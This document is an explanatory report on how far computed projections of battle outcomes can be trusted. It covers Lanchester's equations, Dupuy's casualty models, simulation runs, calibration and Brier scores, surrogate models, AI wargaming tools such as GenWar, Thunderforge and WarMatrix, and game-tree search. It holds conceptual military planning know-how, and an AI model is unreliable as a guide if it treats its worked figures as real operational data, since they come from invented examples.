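# How reliable are computed projections of outcomes in military decisions made under time pressure?

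## What is a computed outcome projection, and how do commanders use one?

An outcome projection is a calculated estimate of what a military action will probably lead to, such as how many vehicles a brigade will lose, how long an advance will take, or how likely an attack is to succeed. Staffs worked out these figures by hand long before they had computers. The software that now produces them is a type of decision support system, a program that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. Some of these programs apply a single formula. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Others combine sensor reports, maps and a combat model, a set of rules or equations that calculates a result from forces, terrain and plans.

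In an invented but ordinary case, a brigade has to cross a river before the enemy brings up reserves, and its staff has an hour to recommend one of three plans. Each plan, which soldiers call a course of action, specifies who does what, where and when. The software returns these figures.

| Course of action | Expected losses (share of vehicles) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rush the standing bridge | 10% | 0.60 |
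| Ford the river upstream at night | 12% | 0.75 |
| Feint at the bridge, cross far downstream | 14% | 0.90 |

The downstream crossing has a slight disadvantage but looks much safer, so the table seems to clearly favor it. Whether the table is enough to justify choosing it depends on where the 0.90 came from and what the commander takes it to mean.

### Where the figures enter the planning

US Army staffs plan through a set sequence called the military decision-making process. The staff works out what the mission requires and what is possible given the enemy, the terrain and the available time. It develops several courses of action, then tests each one against the enemy's likely responses, a step called course-of-action analysis or wargaming. The staff compares the results, the commander picks a plan, and the staff writes the orders.

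Early in planning, the staff uses movement tables, fuel consumption, weapon effects and time-distance factors to check whether the brigade can carry out the plan at all. These calculations are part of the "science" side of detailed planning in the US Army manual that Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense published in translation as *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2023). The staff also has to estimate how strong each side is, which is less exact. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, noted of the Army's 2014 staff manual that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power. Officers use their own judgment, and their estimates strongly affect the wargame results.

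The outcome projection itself is produced during the wargame, when software simulates each plan and reports losses and a chance of success. The staff then uses these figures to compare the plans. If somebody guessed the enemy's strength an hour earlier, a reported 0.90 chance of success depends on that guess, but nobody can tell from the figure. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early in the process become more troublesome as planning continues, and software alone does not change that.

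Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an account of planning for large-scale combat, estimates that a properly staffed division planning cell needs about two days for the full planning sequence, so an hour is very little time. Army trainers also found that in most of their large command exercises, divisions went straight from a rough concept to orders. They skipped course-of-action analysis, the step in which staff consider how the enemy would respond to the plan.

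A human staff can usually weigh two or three courses of action, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025). COA-GPT, an experimental US Army program built on a language model, drafts one in seconds and scores it by simulated gains and losses. That gap is probably the best practical argument for the software. But a staff that has skipped its own wargame has nothing to compare the program's answer with.

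*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations, held licences for the Maven Smart System. Maven's best-known result is that 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That result measures the labour needed to process targets, not how well anyone can predict a battle. Developers and officials have also proposed using such systems to forecast combat outcomes and a plan's chance of success, according to *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024).

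### What a projection rests on

Some projections are based on physical laws. Speed, angle, gravity and drag determine where a ballistic missile lands, and engineers can test a projection by firing a missile and measuring how far it lands from the predicted point.

Projections use engagement data, meaning records of firing trials and earlier combat, to estimate whether the weapon will then destroy its target. These records are an imperfect guide to battle, partly because targets on a test range seldom hide or shoot back. Gallitelli cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who found that firepower in naval warfare consistently achieves less than peacetime tests had led people to expect.

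A projection of what the enemy will do next depends on human choices. Analysts can observe these only indirectly, through words and actions, and an opponent has every reason to mislead with both. Projections further ahead also depend on political choices, such as whether a government gives in after losing a river line. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Gallitelli writes that units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts could not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to go on.

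One chance of success usually mixes several of these ingredients. Suppose the downstream crossing works only if three things happen. The engineers' bridge must bear the load (0.99), the artillery must suppress the far bank (0.96), and the enemy must fall for the feint and keep his reserve in the wrong place (0.95). If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, they multiply:

0.99 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

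If the probability that the enemy believes the feint is only 0.5, the product drops to 0.48, and the safest plan in the table becomes the riskiest. Perfect knowledge of the bridge, by contrast, would raise the original figure by less than one percentage point. The result depends mainly on the 0.95 probability assigned to the enemy believing the feint, which did not come from physics or firing trials.

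Probasco and several co-authors built a rule around this difference, first in the 2024 paper and then in a longer brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025). In their framework, commanders should ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people and the machine work together. The rule, which falls under scope, is that any projection deserves extra scrutiny unless it rests on both well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. They compare combat with the weather, which obeys known physics and which instruments record in enormous detail, but which forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead. Combat has neither advantage. Adversaries conceal their rarest and most valuable capabilities, and for some of the events that people want to forecast, such as uprisings,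 there are at most a few hundred historical cases.

The rule's warning arguably applies to nearly everything a commander wants to know, because the predictions it exempts, such as that a shell will come down, rarely require a computer. That makes it little help in choosing among plans within an hour. It is more useful within a single projection, where the staff can use it to decide which of the multiplied figures to question first. In the river case, that is the figure for the feint.

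Extra scrutiny cannot remove all uncertainty, though. Probasco and colleagues distinguish reducible uncertainty, which more or better information removes, from irreducible uncertainty, which remains. They illustrate the second kind with a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but knowing this doesn't help predict the next toss. Whether a riverbed will carry a tank is a reducible uncertainty, because a reconnaissance team can find out. What the enemy commander will decide tomorrow is irreducible if he has not decided yet, and they compare predicting it to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. It can become reducible once he has issued his orders, because an intercepted message can then reveal his decision.

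Probasco and colleagues argue that AI may reduce the number of unknowns but cannot eliminate them. Not everyone accepts this limit. A Russian statement they quote refers to AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment".

Probasco and colleagues also think wording matters. A system could report a 90% chance of an uprising, or it could report that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of the cases where analysts had seen certain indicators. They prefer the second form because it presents a record and leaves the prediction to the reader. It would be even better to include the number of cases, since 90% could mean nine out of ten or 900 out of 1,000.

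### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

People who call a projection reliable may mean any of three things, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Accuracy is closeness to what happens. If the software projects losses of 14% and the brigade loses 15%, the projection was accurate.

Ranking means putting the options in the right order. If the true losses for the three plans would have been 20%, 24% and 28%, every projection in the table is half the true figure, but the order is right, and a commander who wanted the plan with the lowest losses would have chosen correctly. If the true figures would have been 13%, 12% and 11%, no projection is off by more than three points, but the order is reversed. When plans have similar projected losses, small errors can change their order. Commanders rarely discover such a mistake, because the brigade crosses the river once, by one route, and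 nobody learns what the losses would have been on the other two.

An accurate forecast may even contain no ranking of the options. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and heard that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire, so the prediction was accurate but gave him no basis for deciding whether to attack.

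A system that assigns probabilities is well calibrated if outcomes it rates at 0.9 happen about nine times in ten and outcomes it rates at 0.6 happen about six times in ten. A single event can hardly test this, because an attack given a 0.9 chance of success should still fail about one time in ten. Testing calibration requires many forecasts and a way to score them.

The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

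score = (probability − result)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. If an attack fails, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36. If the attack succeeds, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Confident forecasts therefore improve the score if the forecaster has grounds for them, but confident errors worsen it sharply. If 60% of a long series of attacks succeed, a program that rates each attack at 0.6 averages 0.24. A program that rates each at 0.9 averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

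A good Brier score still does not show that a system can identify the best plan. Suppose one program gives the success rates in the river table, which are exactly right, and a second gives every plan the same 0.75. Over many such sets of three plans, with each plan tried equally often, the second program is also perfectly calibrated, because 0.75 is the average success rate. It scores about 0.19, close to the first program's 0.17, yet it gives a commander no help in choosing between the plans.

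### Validation, and what a good plan is

Validation is the test, done before a battle, of whether a model represents the real world well enough for a stated use. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model built to guide long-term investment may rest on assumptions that make it unfit for an urgent operational decision. Engineers can compare the simulated behaviour of missiles, tanks and ships with the real thing, but models of whole battles and campaigns are harder to check this way. Drawing on a 2022 literature review, Probasco and colleagues report that few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. Staffs use them anyway, and Probasco and colleagues see modest value in using them to structure a decision and challenge a commander's assumptions. That value does not justify stating a projection to two decimal places, as in 0.90.

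In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) accepts validation and calibration as grounds for trusting a system that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the vehicle. He thinks they help least with plans and predictions. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. He wants commanders to ask whether the people and machines, working together, detect change and adapt to it. He is right about plans, since a single outcome is weak evidence about the choice behind it. The argument seems weaker for stated probabilities. If a program gives each of a hundred clearly defined events a probability of 0.9 and only sixty happen, there is little doubt that its probabilities were too high. However, it is difficult to get a hundred comparable cases from a war.

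Army doctrine judges a plan separately from the accuracy of its predictions. Harrell quotes a passage by which a plan can be good even if events depart from it, as long as it helps the force respond well to surprises. A plan is workable if the brigade can carry it out with the fuel, roads, bridging and hours it has. The downstream crossing could meet all these requirements, and the enemy could still ignore the feint and be waiting on the far bank. The projection would then have been wrong even though the plan was workable. If the staff had kept a battalion back near the ford, it might even have been a good plan.

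## How does a simulation calculate the result of a battle?

For each way of crossing the river, the staff's software reported a share of vehicles lost and a chance of success. Figures like these come from a combat model, which can be as simple as a pair of equations or as detailed as a program that tracks every vehicle. This section starts with the equations because readers can check them by hand and see how an error in an input changes the result.

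### Lanchester's equations

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for two forces that shoot at each other until one is gone. A Russian, Mikhail Osipov, arrived at much the same mathematics independently at about that time. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers still fighting on each side. Let a be the number of opponents that one A soldier puts out of action per hour, and b the same for one B soldier. Then

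dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The first line means that A's losses per hour equal the number of B soldiers still shooting, multiplied by the rate at which each one hits a target. A's own numbers do not affect its losses because Lanchester assumed aimed fire, in which every soldier can see a target and switches to a new one when that target falls.

It is possible to find the winner without tracing the battle hour by hour. Multiply the first equation by 2aA and the second by 2bB, and the right-hand sides become identical:

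2aA × dA/dt = −2abAB

2bB × dB/dt = −2abAB

The left-hand sides are the rates at which aA² and bB² change. Both quantities fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays fixed throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is positive, B runs out of soldiers first, and A has √(constant ÷ a) left. Under this rule, called the square law, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its soldiers, so a force outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective to break even. This is because the larger side can concentrate its fire. If 1,000 rifles face 200 machine guns, each with the firepower of 25 rifles, five rifles can aim at every gun. Each gun then lasts a fifth as long as a rifle would if the sides had equal numbers, and it does the damage of only five rifles before it is lost, so the fight is a draw.

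Suppose A starts with 1,000 soldiers and B with 800. Only the ratio of a to b affects the number of survivors, so we can set a to 1.

| Effectiveness of one B soldier (b) | aA² − bB² | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 360,000 | A | 600 |
| 1.5 | 40,000 | A | 200 |
| 1.6 | −24,000 | B | about 122 |

The winner changes when b passes 1.5625 times a, which is the square of 1,000/800. A staff that estimates b at 1.55 times a will project that A wins with 89 survivors, and a staff that estimates it at 1.58 will project that B wins with 84. Those estimates differ by 2%, and no army can measure the relative quality of two forces that precisely. If b is 1.5 times a, A beats 800 soldiers but loses to 817, so missing 17 men in reconnaissance would also lead a staff to project the wrong winner. The projected length of the battle depends on b too. If each A soldier puts one opponent out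 of action every ten hours, the battle lasts about 11 hours when b equals a and about 19 when b is 1.5 times a.

Errors in estimating soldiers' effectiveness matter much less when one side is far larger. With 2,000 soldiers, A would win unless each B soldier were more than 6.25 times as effective as each of A's. But commanders seldom need a computer to predict the winner of such a lopsided battle.

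Choosing the wrong equation can do as much harm as choosing the wrong number. When each side fires blindly into an area where it believes the enemy to be, a larger force also offers more targets, and losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The difference aA − bB, without the squares, now stays constant. With b at 1.5, that difference is 1,000 − 1,200 = −200, and B wins with about 133 survivors. A won under aimed fire with the same forces and the same relative effectiveness. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman combined the two sets of equations to describe an ambush, in which hidden attackers aim and their victims fire blindly. In his equations, ten ambushers can defeat a hundred soldiers with five ambushers surviving, if hiding makes each ambusher a thousand times as effective as each opponent.

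Joshua Epstein, who has built models of war, objected that in Lanchester's equations neither side can retreat and crowding never limits how many soldiers can fire at one target. In the 1990s essay *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver called the fixed-rate equations largely irrelevant to the simulations that the Pentagon ran. Those simulations describe a battle by many variables, including terrain, the defender's preparations and exposed flanks. They recalculate the loss rates at every time step, and a force can withdraw or change its tactics during the battle. Within one step, a program may still use a Lanchester equation for the close fighting in one area.

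This answers the objection about retreat. The sensitivity to inputs is harder to remove, because someone still has to supply the loss rates, and a large simulation needs many more than two.

### Force scores

In a force-score model, analysts give every weapon a score for its killing power, add up the scores on each side and multiply the totals by factors for the circumstances. In an invented example, the brigade at the river has 100 points and the defenders have 60. If good terrain multiplies the defenders' strength by 1.3 and prepared positions multiply it by 1.4, their total rises to about 109, so the attacker is slightly weaker despite its much higher initial score.

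The best-documented models of this kind are those of Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian. His first was the Quantified Judgment Model, and its successor is the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model. The Dupuy Institute has published how both calculate casualties. For battles after 1900, the older model starts with a standard daily loss of 2.8% for an attacker and 1.5% for a defender. It multiplies this rate by factors for the force's size and mission, the ratio of strengths, day or night, and special conditions.

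The newer model estimates losses by multiplying the number of people by 0.04 for an attacker or 0.06 for a defender, then applying twelve further factors, including posture, terrain, weather, season, fatigue, surprise, river crossings and the quality of the opposing troops. Complete surprise can multiply losses by 2.5, an assault across a beach by 2, and a clearly better opponent by 1.5. For an attacking force of more than 15,000, the highest daily loss the model can calculate is 18% without those three factors and 135% with all of them. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that the model can return losses above 100%.

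Small errors compound when the factors are multiplied together. If each of the twelve factors is 10% too high, the projected losses will be about three times too high. In practice some factors will be too high and others too low, and independent errors of around 10% would typically leave the product off by about a third. Several factors are also matters of opinion. In the river case, the surprise factor would represent the enemy's response to the feint, and an officer would have to choose its value before the battle.

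Models have also been checked only against certain kinds of battles. Dupuy's models were fitted to and checked against 149 historical engagements, most of which lasted one to three days, and the Dupuy Institute advises less confidence outside that range. When analysts ran the newer model for 12 hours, it returned exactly half the casualties and half the advance of a 24-hour run. In real battles, casualties and advance are not proportional to time, because short battles tend to consist entirely of intense fighting, while longer ones include lulls. The worst of a river crossing may be over in three hours, so scaling down a full day's result would probably understate the losses.

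### Individual units and random draws

Dupuy's formula returns the same answer every time for the same inputs. More detailed simulations include chance and follow each tank, aircraft or squad separately. The program moves every unit a short distance along its route, then works out which units can see each other, given the terrain, the range and the light. A unit that sees an enemy may fire. If the chance of a hit, based on firing trials, is 0.6, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a hit when the number is below 0.6. It removes the casualties, advances the clock and repeats these steps. One complete pass through the battle is a simulation run, and a second run from the same starting position will usually end differently.

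The spread of results can be more informative than the average. Suppose that 80% of the runs of the downstream crossing end with 5% of the brigade's vehicles lost. In the other 20%, enemy artillery hits the bridge while vehicles are on it, and the brigade loses half its vehicles. The average loss is 14%, the figure in the staff's table, although no run had a loss close to that. A commander would want to know about the runs with heavy losses, which the average doesn't show.

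According to Davis and colleagues, modellers left chance out of large-scale simulations partly because older computers could not handle the extra runs it required. The modellers assumed that lucky and unlucky events would cancel out across a big battle. Davis and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable for high-level battles but did not know when it held. They were sure it failed where one side could consistently exploit longer-range weapons.

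Even in a detailed simulation, the rules for when units attack or withdraw can produce non-monotonicity, in which giving one side more strength makes its calculated result worse.

### Sampling error and model error

If 60 of 100 runs end in success, the software reports a 60% chance. Another 100 runs might give 55 or 66. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the figure that endless runs of the same model would give. For a probability p estimated from n runs,

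standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If an outcome has a probability of 0.6, the standard error of an estimate from 100 runs is about five percentage points. With 10,000 runs, it is about half a point. A tenfold gain in precision therefore requires a hundred times as many runs.

This affects comparisons between plans. After 100 runs of each plan, the gap between 0.75 for the ford and 0.90 for the downstream crossing is nearly three times its standard error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though a gap of three points easily could be.

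Model error comes from wrong assumptions or inputs, and more runs don't reduce it. If the 0.95 for the feint should have been 0.5, 10,000 runs will still give a 0.90 chance of success instead of 0.48, and the small standard error of 0.3 percentage points will make the wrong estimate look precise.

When time is short, a staff would do better to use its runs to test different inputs. A thousand runs split equally among five guesses about the feint still leave a standard error below four points for each guess. They would also show how much the result depends on the guess, which is more useful to a commander than a more precise estimate based on one guess.

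### Learned approximations

Detailed simulations can be slow. If one run takes ten minutes, 10,000 runs will take 69 days on a single computer. More computers shorten the wait, but a headquarters in the field may not have them.

Analysts can do most of the computing before a crisis by building a learned approximation, also called a surrogate model. They run the slow simulation with thousands of combinations of inputs and record the results. They then train a neural network, or fit a simpler formula, to reproduce each result from its inputs. During planning, the staff enters the current situation and gets an answer in a fraction of a second.

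The network learns to match the simulation, so it reproduces any errors in the simulation's model and adds some of its own. Lanchester's equations show where the added error can be worst. A wins with 322 survivors when b is 1.4 and with 200 when b is 1.5. An approximation that learned from those cases and continued the trend in a straight line would predict that A still wins at 1.6, with 78 survivors, but under the equations B wins. The number of survivors falls most steeply just before the winner changes, which is also where a commander most needs the right answer. Training on more cases near that point would help, if the analysts know where it is.

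Davis and colleagues recommended a related approach long before neural networks became the usual tool. They wanted analysts to draw on experiments with detailed models when building simple ones, but warned against working only from the bottom up. They said analysts should also use historical and large-scale evidence to correct the detailed model, since those who study only small engagements can miss conditions on which their conclusions depend.

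### Learned behaviour for simulated units

A simulation needs a way to choose the enemy's actions. Davis and colleagues complained that analysts had to write scripts for their forces in advance and then adjust them by hand over many repetitions, because the simulated forces adapted too little to events. An alternative is reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program controls the units, tries different actions over many simulated battles and gradually favours those that lead to better results.

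The German project GhostPlay@Sea applies AI to fleets of uncrewed vessels. The company 21strategies presented it in Berlin in November 2026 with Helmut Schmidt University and several arms manufacturers, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026). The project made about 5,000 simulation runs. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that results depended less on the number or quality of the individual vessels than on how well their capabilities worked together. Tactics from large language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. Monroy's *First test* (2026) adds that a purely defensive posture often failed in the simulations and that a first trial with NATO has taken place off the Danish coast.

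Those wins and losses happened under the simulation's rules. If a simulation underrates ships' defences against missiles, for example, agents trained in it will learn to attack too readily, and attacking will look best even across thousands of runs. The comparison between language models and specialised agents is therefore stronger evidence about which plays the simulation better than about which would plan a real naval battle better.

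The US Air Force wants learned behaviour on both sides of its wargames. In 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" and react in real time, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war (the confusion of acting without knowing where the enemy is or what he intends) "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for friendly forces. He suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

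Personas could improve simulated opponents by making them less predictable and less like Americans. It is much harder to establish whether those opponents would resemble a particular enemy. Losey notes that China has fought no recent major regional war that the United States could observe. David Deptula, a retired general, sees this as a reason to simulate Chinese decisions in more depth. The lack of such a war also leaves analysts with little evidence for checking a simulated Chinese commander.

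### Language models that set up and read simulations

Preparing a detailed simulation often takes far longer than running it. US defence organisations widely use a program called the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM) to simulate weapons and battles. A team of specialists may need a month or more to enter the forces, tactics and terrain for one scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). A staff with an hour to choose a crossing could use AFSIM only if somebody had already prepared the scenario.

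The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that works for the US government, built GenWar to remove this delay. A user describes a plan in plain English, a language model translates it into AFSIM inputs, and AFSIM calculates the result. Breaking Defense reports that the translation takes minutes. That probably applies to changes within a prepared scenario, since Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) says that the laboratory could get a new scenario running in under two weeks. The laboratory's test scenario had two friendly players and one enemy, each of which could be played by a person or a language model.

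Keeping the language model out of the calculation is a sensible design. If the model produces something physically impossible, such as 16 aircraft landing on the moon (an APL manager's example), AFSIM rejects it. But AFSIM will accept an error that is physically possible. If the language model places the enemy's reserve ten kilometres from where the user meant, or gives it 40 tanks instead of 60, AFSIM will calculate the result of a different battle from the one the user intended. A staff can catch such errors by reading the translated inputs back before the run.

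APL's other system, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), has no such check. Language models play officials, advisers and foreign leaders, and one may also judge the outcome. APL's James Miller told a conference that with no human players, the game "loves to go off the rails". He and his colleagues still see value in running hundreds of games in a few days, because unusual results can draw attention to possibilities people had overlooked. They do not present the results as forecasts.

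In October 2025 Johns Hopkins APL (2025) brought this work together in a GenWar Lab, with a dedicated building due to open in 2026. One part serves tabletop exercises and another, GenWar Sim, runs on AFSIM. AI players in GenWar Sim are also meant to propose and test their own moves. The laboratory's announcements describe faster preparation and a wider range of options, but give no figures on how often the simulated results have matched real events or even exercises.

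Thunderforge is closer to use in working headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted the software to summarise information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks. The first users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Anduril, a weapons company, has been connecting Scale's language models to its own modelling and simulation software, according to Scale AI.

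An official told Defense One (2025) that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge to run simulations and assess courses of action during its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several AI agents that criticise a plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. At that stage, running the Pentagon's own detailed simulations was still a goal.

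The main published result for Thunderforge concerns speed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, relays a report that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require. The summary attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization". It also promotes a Scale AI eBook, and the advertisement for that book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the 36% to planning time in general. A real gain in mission analysis would leave more time for wargaming, but it would not show whether the projected losses or chances of success are right.

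The US Air Force first used its own system, WarMatrix, in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that more than 150 participants completed over six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war. People judged the outcomes using physics-based models, and the system recorded decisions and evidence so that analysts could trace them. Such records would make it easier to find the assumption behind a bad projection. Playing through about six days of war took two weeks, a pace better suited to designing future forces than to making an urgent decision.

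DIU's *All Players* (2026), a request for new training simulators, states that the Pentagon "lacks the ability to rehearse, validate and iterate" war plans at the scale and speed it needs. Independent readers have little evidence for judging the newer planning tools because few complete systems have been tested publicly. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design for such a tool, attributes the shortage of public tests to security rules and commercial secrecy.

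*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes a Chinese system that uses language models to analyse the results of simulated battles. The models extract data from the simulation's output, call separate tools to calculate hit rates and draw charts, and write a report with recommendations for each side. The whole process takes roughly one to five minutes. Zhang and Li, who work for the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, also cite Chinese research that uses language models to generate the scenarios.

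Three people and three language models scored the reports out of ten. Breaking the job into steps raised scores, especially for the more complex reports. For a report that summarised repeated trials, the human scores rose from about 6.0 to 7.8 with the largest model. Accuracy of the data analysis counted for 30% of the score and attractive layout for 20%. The scoring did not cover whether the simulated battles resembled real ones.

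The reports also rested on very few runs. Zhang and Li simulated five cases with ten trials each. If the true success rate is 60%, the standard error over ten trials is about 15 percentage points, so one configuration could succeed eight times and another six through luck alone. A language model that explains why the first configuration did better may be giving a fluent explanation for a difference that arose by chance.

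## How does a program search through moves and countermoves?

A combat model calculates what happens when two plans meet, but somebody has to supply both plans. A search program produces them itself by trying the moves open to Blue (planners' usual name for their own side), trying the replies open to Red (the enemy), and scoring the resulting positions. Chess programs made this method famous. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to give commanders a similar ability to look ahead, it named the project Deep Green after Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

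### Game trees and minimax

The possible moves and replies form a game tree. Its root is the present position, each branch is a move, and each path from the root to a tip is one way the fight could go. In a small version of the river crossing, Blue either rushes the bridge or uses the ford. Red sees this choice and sends its reserve to either the bridge or the ford. Blue's chances of success on each of the four paths are as follows.

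| Blue's move | Red's reserve goes to the bridge | Red's reserve goes to the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Rush the bridge | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Use the ford | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The program works backwards from the tips. If Blue rushes the bridge, Red's best answer is to defend it, which leaves Blue with a 0.3 chance. If Blue uses the ford, Red's best answer leaves Blue with a 0.5 chance. Blue should therefore use the ford. This rule, called minimax, picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Averaging Red's two answers would have rated both plans at 0.6 and hidden the difference. If the four numbers are right and Red has no other answer, Blue has at least a 0.5 chance at the ford, whether or not Red chooses its best answer.

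Real trees are much bigger. A chess player has roughly 30 choices at each move. With 30 choices per move, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play after four turns (two by each side) and 30⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹¹, after eight. A computer that scores a million positions a second would search the four-turn tree in less than a second and the eight-turn tree in about seven and a half days. A commander whose ten platoons can each do any of five things has nearly ten million combinations to choose from in a single turn.

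### Pruning, evaluation and sampling

A program can skip branches that can't affect the result, a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has examined the ford and found that Blue is sure of 0.5 there. It then examines the bridge, where the first Red reply it tries leaves Blue with 0.3. It can skip Red's other reply, because the bridge is already worse for Blue than the ford. Pruning always gives the same result as a full search. It cuts the eight-turn tree from 656 billion positions to about 1.6 million if the program examines the best moves first, but saves nothing if it examines the worst moves first.

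If a combat model takes a second to evaluate each position, searching even 1.6 million positions would take almost 19 days. Programs therefore also use cruder pruning, dropping moves that merely look poor. This can discard either side's best move.

Few searches reach the end of the game. The program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores an unfinished position. A simple one for chess adds up the values of the pieces. A military one might combine vehicles left, ground gained and time used, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

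Monte Carlo tree search relies less on such a formula. The program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the root, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. It adds that move to the tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game out quickly, often with partly random moves.
4. It records the result at every position along the path, which changes which branches look promising next time.

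A common way to pick a branch in the first step is to add a bonus for neglect to its average result so far:

score = average result + √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of times the program has visited the position and n is the number of times it has tried this move. If one move has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and another 0.5 over 20, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the program next tries the move with the lower average. As the number of tries grows, the bonus shrinks and the program tries the better move most often.

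Early averages can be badly misleading. Suppose a Blue move scores 0.9 against 29 of Red's 30 possible replies and 0 against the other one. If the playouts pick Red's replies at random, the move averages 0.87, although a competent enemy would choose the reply that holds it to 0. The program will find that reply and concentrate on it if it has enough time, but it may recommend the move if it has little.

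A current military example searches only one side's moves, not the countermoves. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that places up to 16 platoons among 14 areas on a peninsula north of Stockholm, which allows about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The program starts with 256 widely varied arrangements and simulates the battle for each. It then makes new arrangements by moving one platoon in a good arrangement or combining two good ones, and drops the worst arrangement after each addition. For ten platoons, it reaches its recommendations after about 4,500 simulations, although 2.9 × 10¹¹ arrangements are possible.

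Red's platoons, however, follow routes recorded from a 2003 demonstration and keep to them whatever Blue does, until they lose. Schubert and colleagues take the result of each fight from US Army tables and ignore terrain and weather. After each Blue victory the program does look for new positions for the surviving platoons, so Blue adapts and Red doesn't. The best arrangement is therefore the best answer to one enemy plan that Blue already has in hand. It may be a poor answer to an enemy who notices where Blue is waiting and takes another road. (Picking the top score out of thousands also favours arrangements that the model has overrated.)

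### Why war differs from chess

In chess the players take turns. In war both sides move at once, often before either can see what the other has decided. If Red must commit its reserve without knowing where Blue will cross, neither plan in the small table is right every time. If Blue always uses the ford, Red can wait there and hold Blue to 0.5. If Blue instead picks at random, with one chance in four of rushing the bridge, its chance of success is 0.6 wherever the reserve goes:

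reserve at the bridge: 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6

reserve at the ford: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

Keeping the choice secret is worth 0.1 to Blue here, and a program that makes the sides take turns cannot find that gain. I doubt many commanders would roll dice to choose a crossing, but the gain is a reason to be unpredictable.

In USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), Paul Cohen, a University of Southern California computer scientist who worked on Deep Green, pointed to two more differences between chess and battle. Chess pieces move in separate steps, but military units move continuously, so there is no obvious point at which to start the next branch. His group had the program branch only when units met, finished a task or got in each other's way. Commanders also see only part of the battlefield, while chess players see the whole board.

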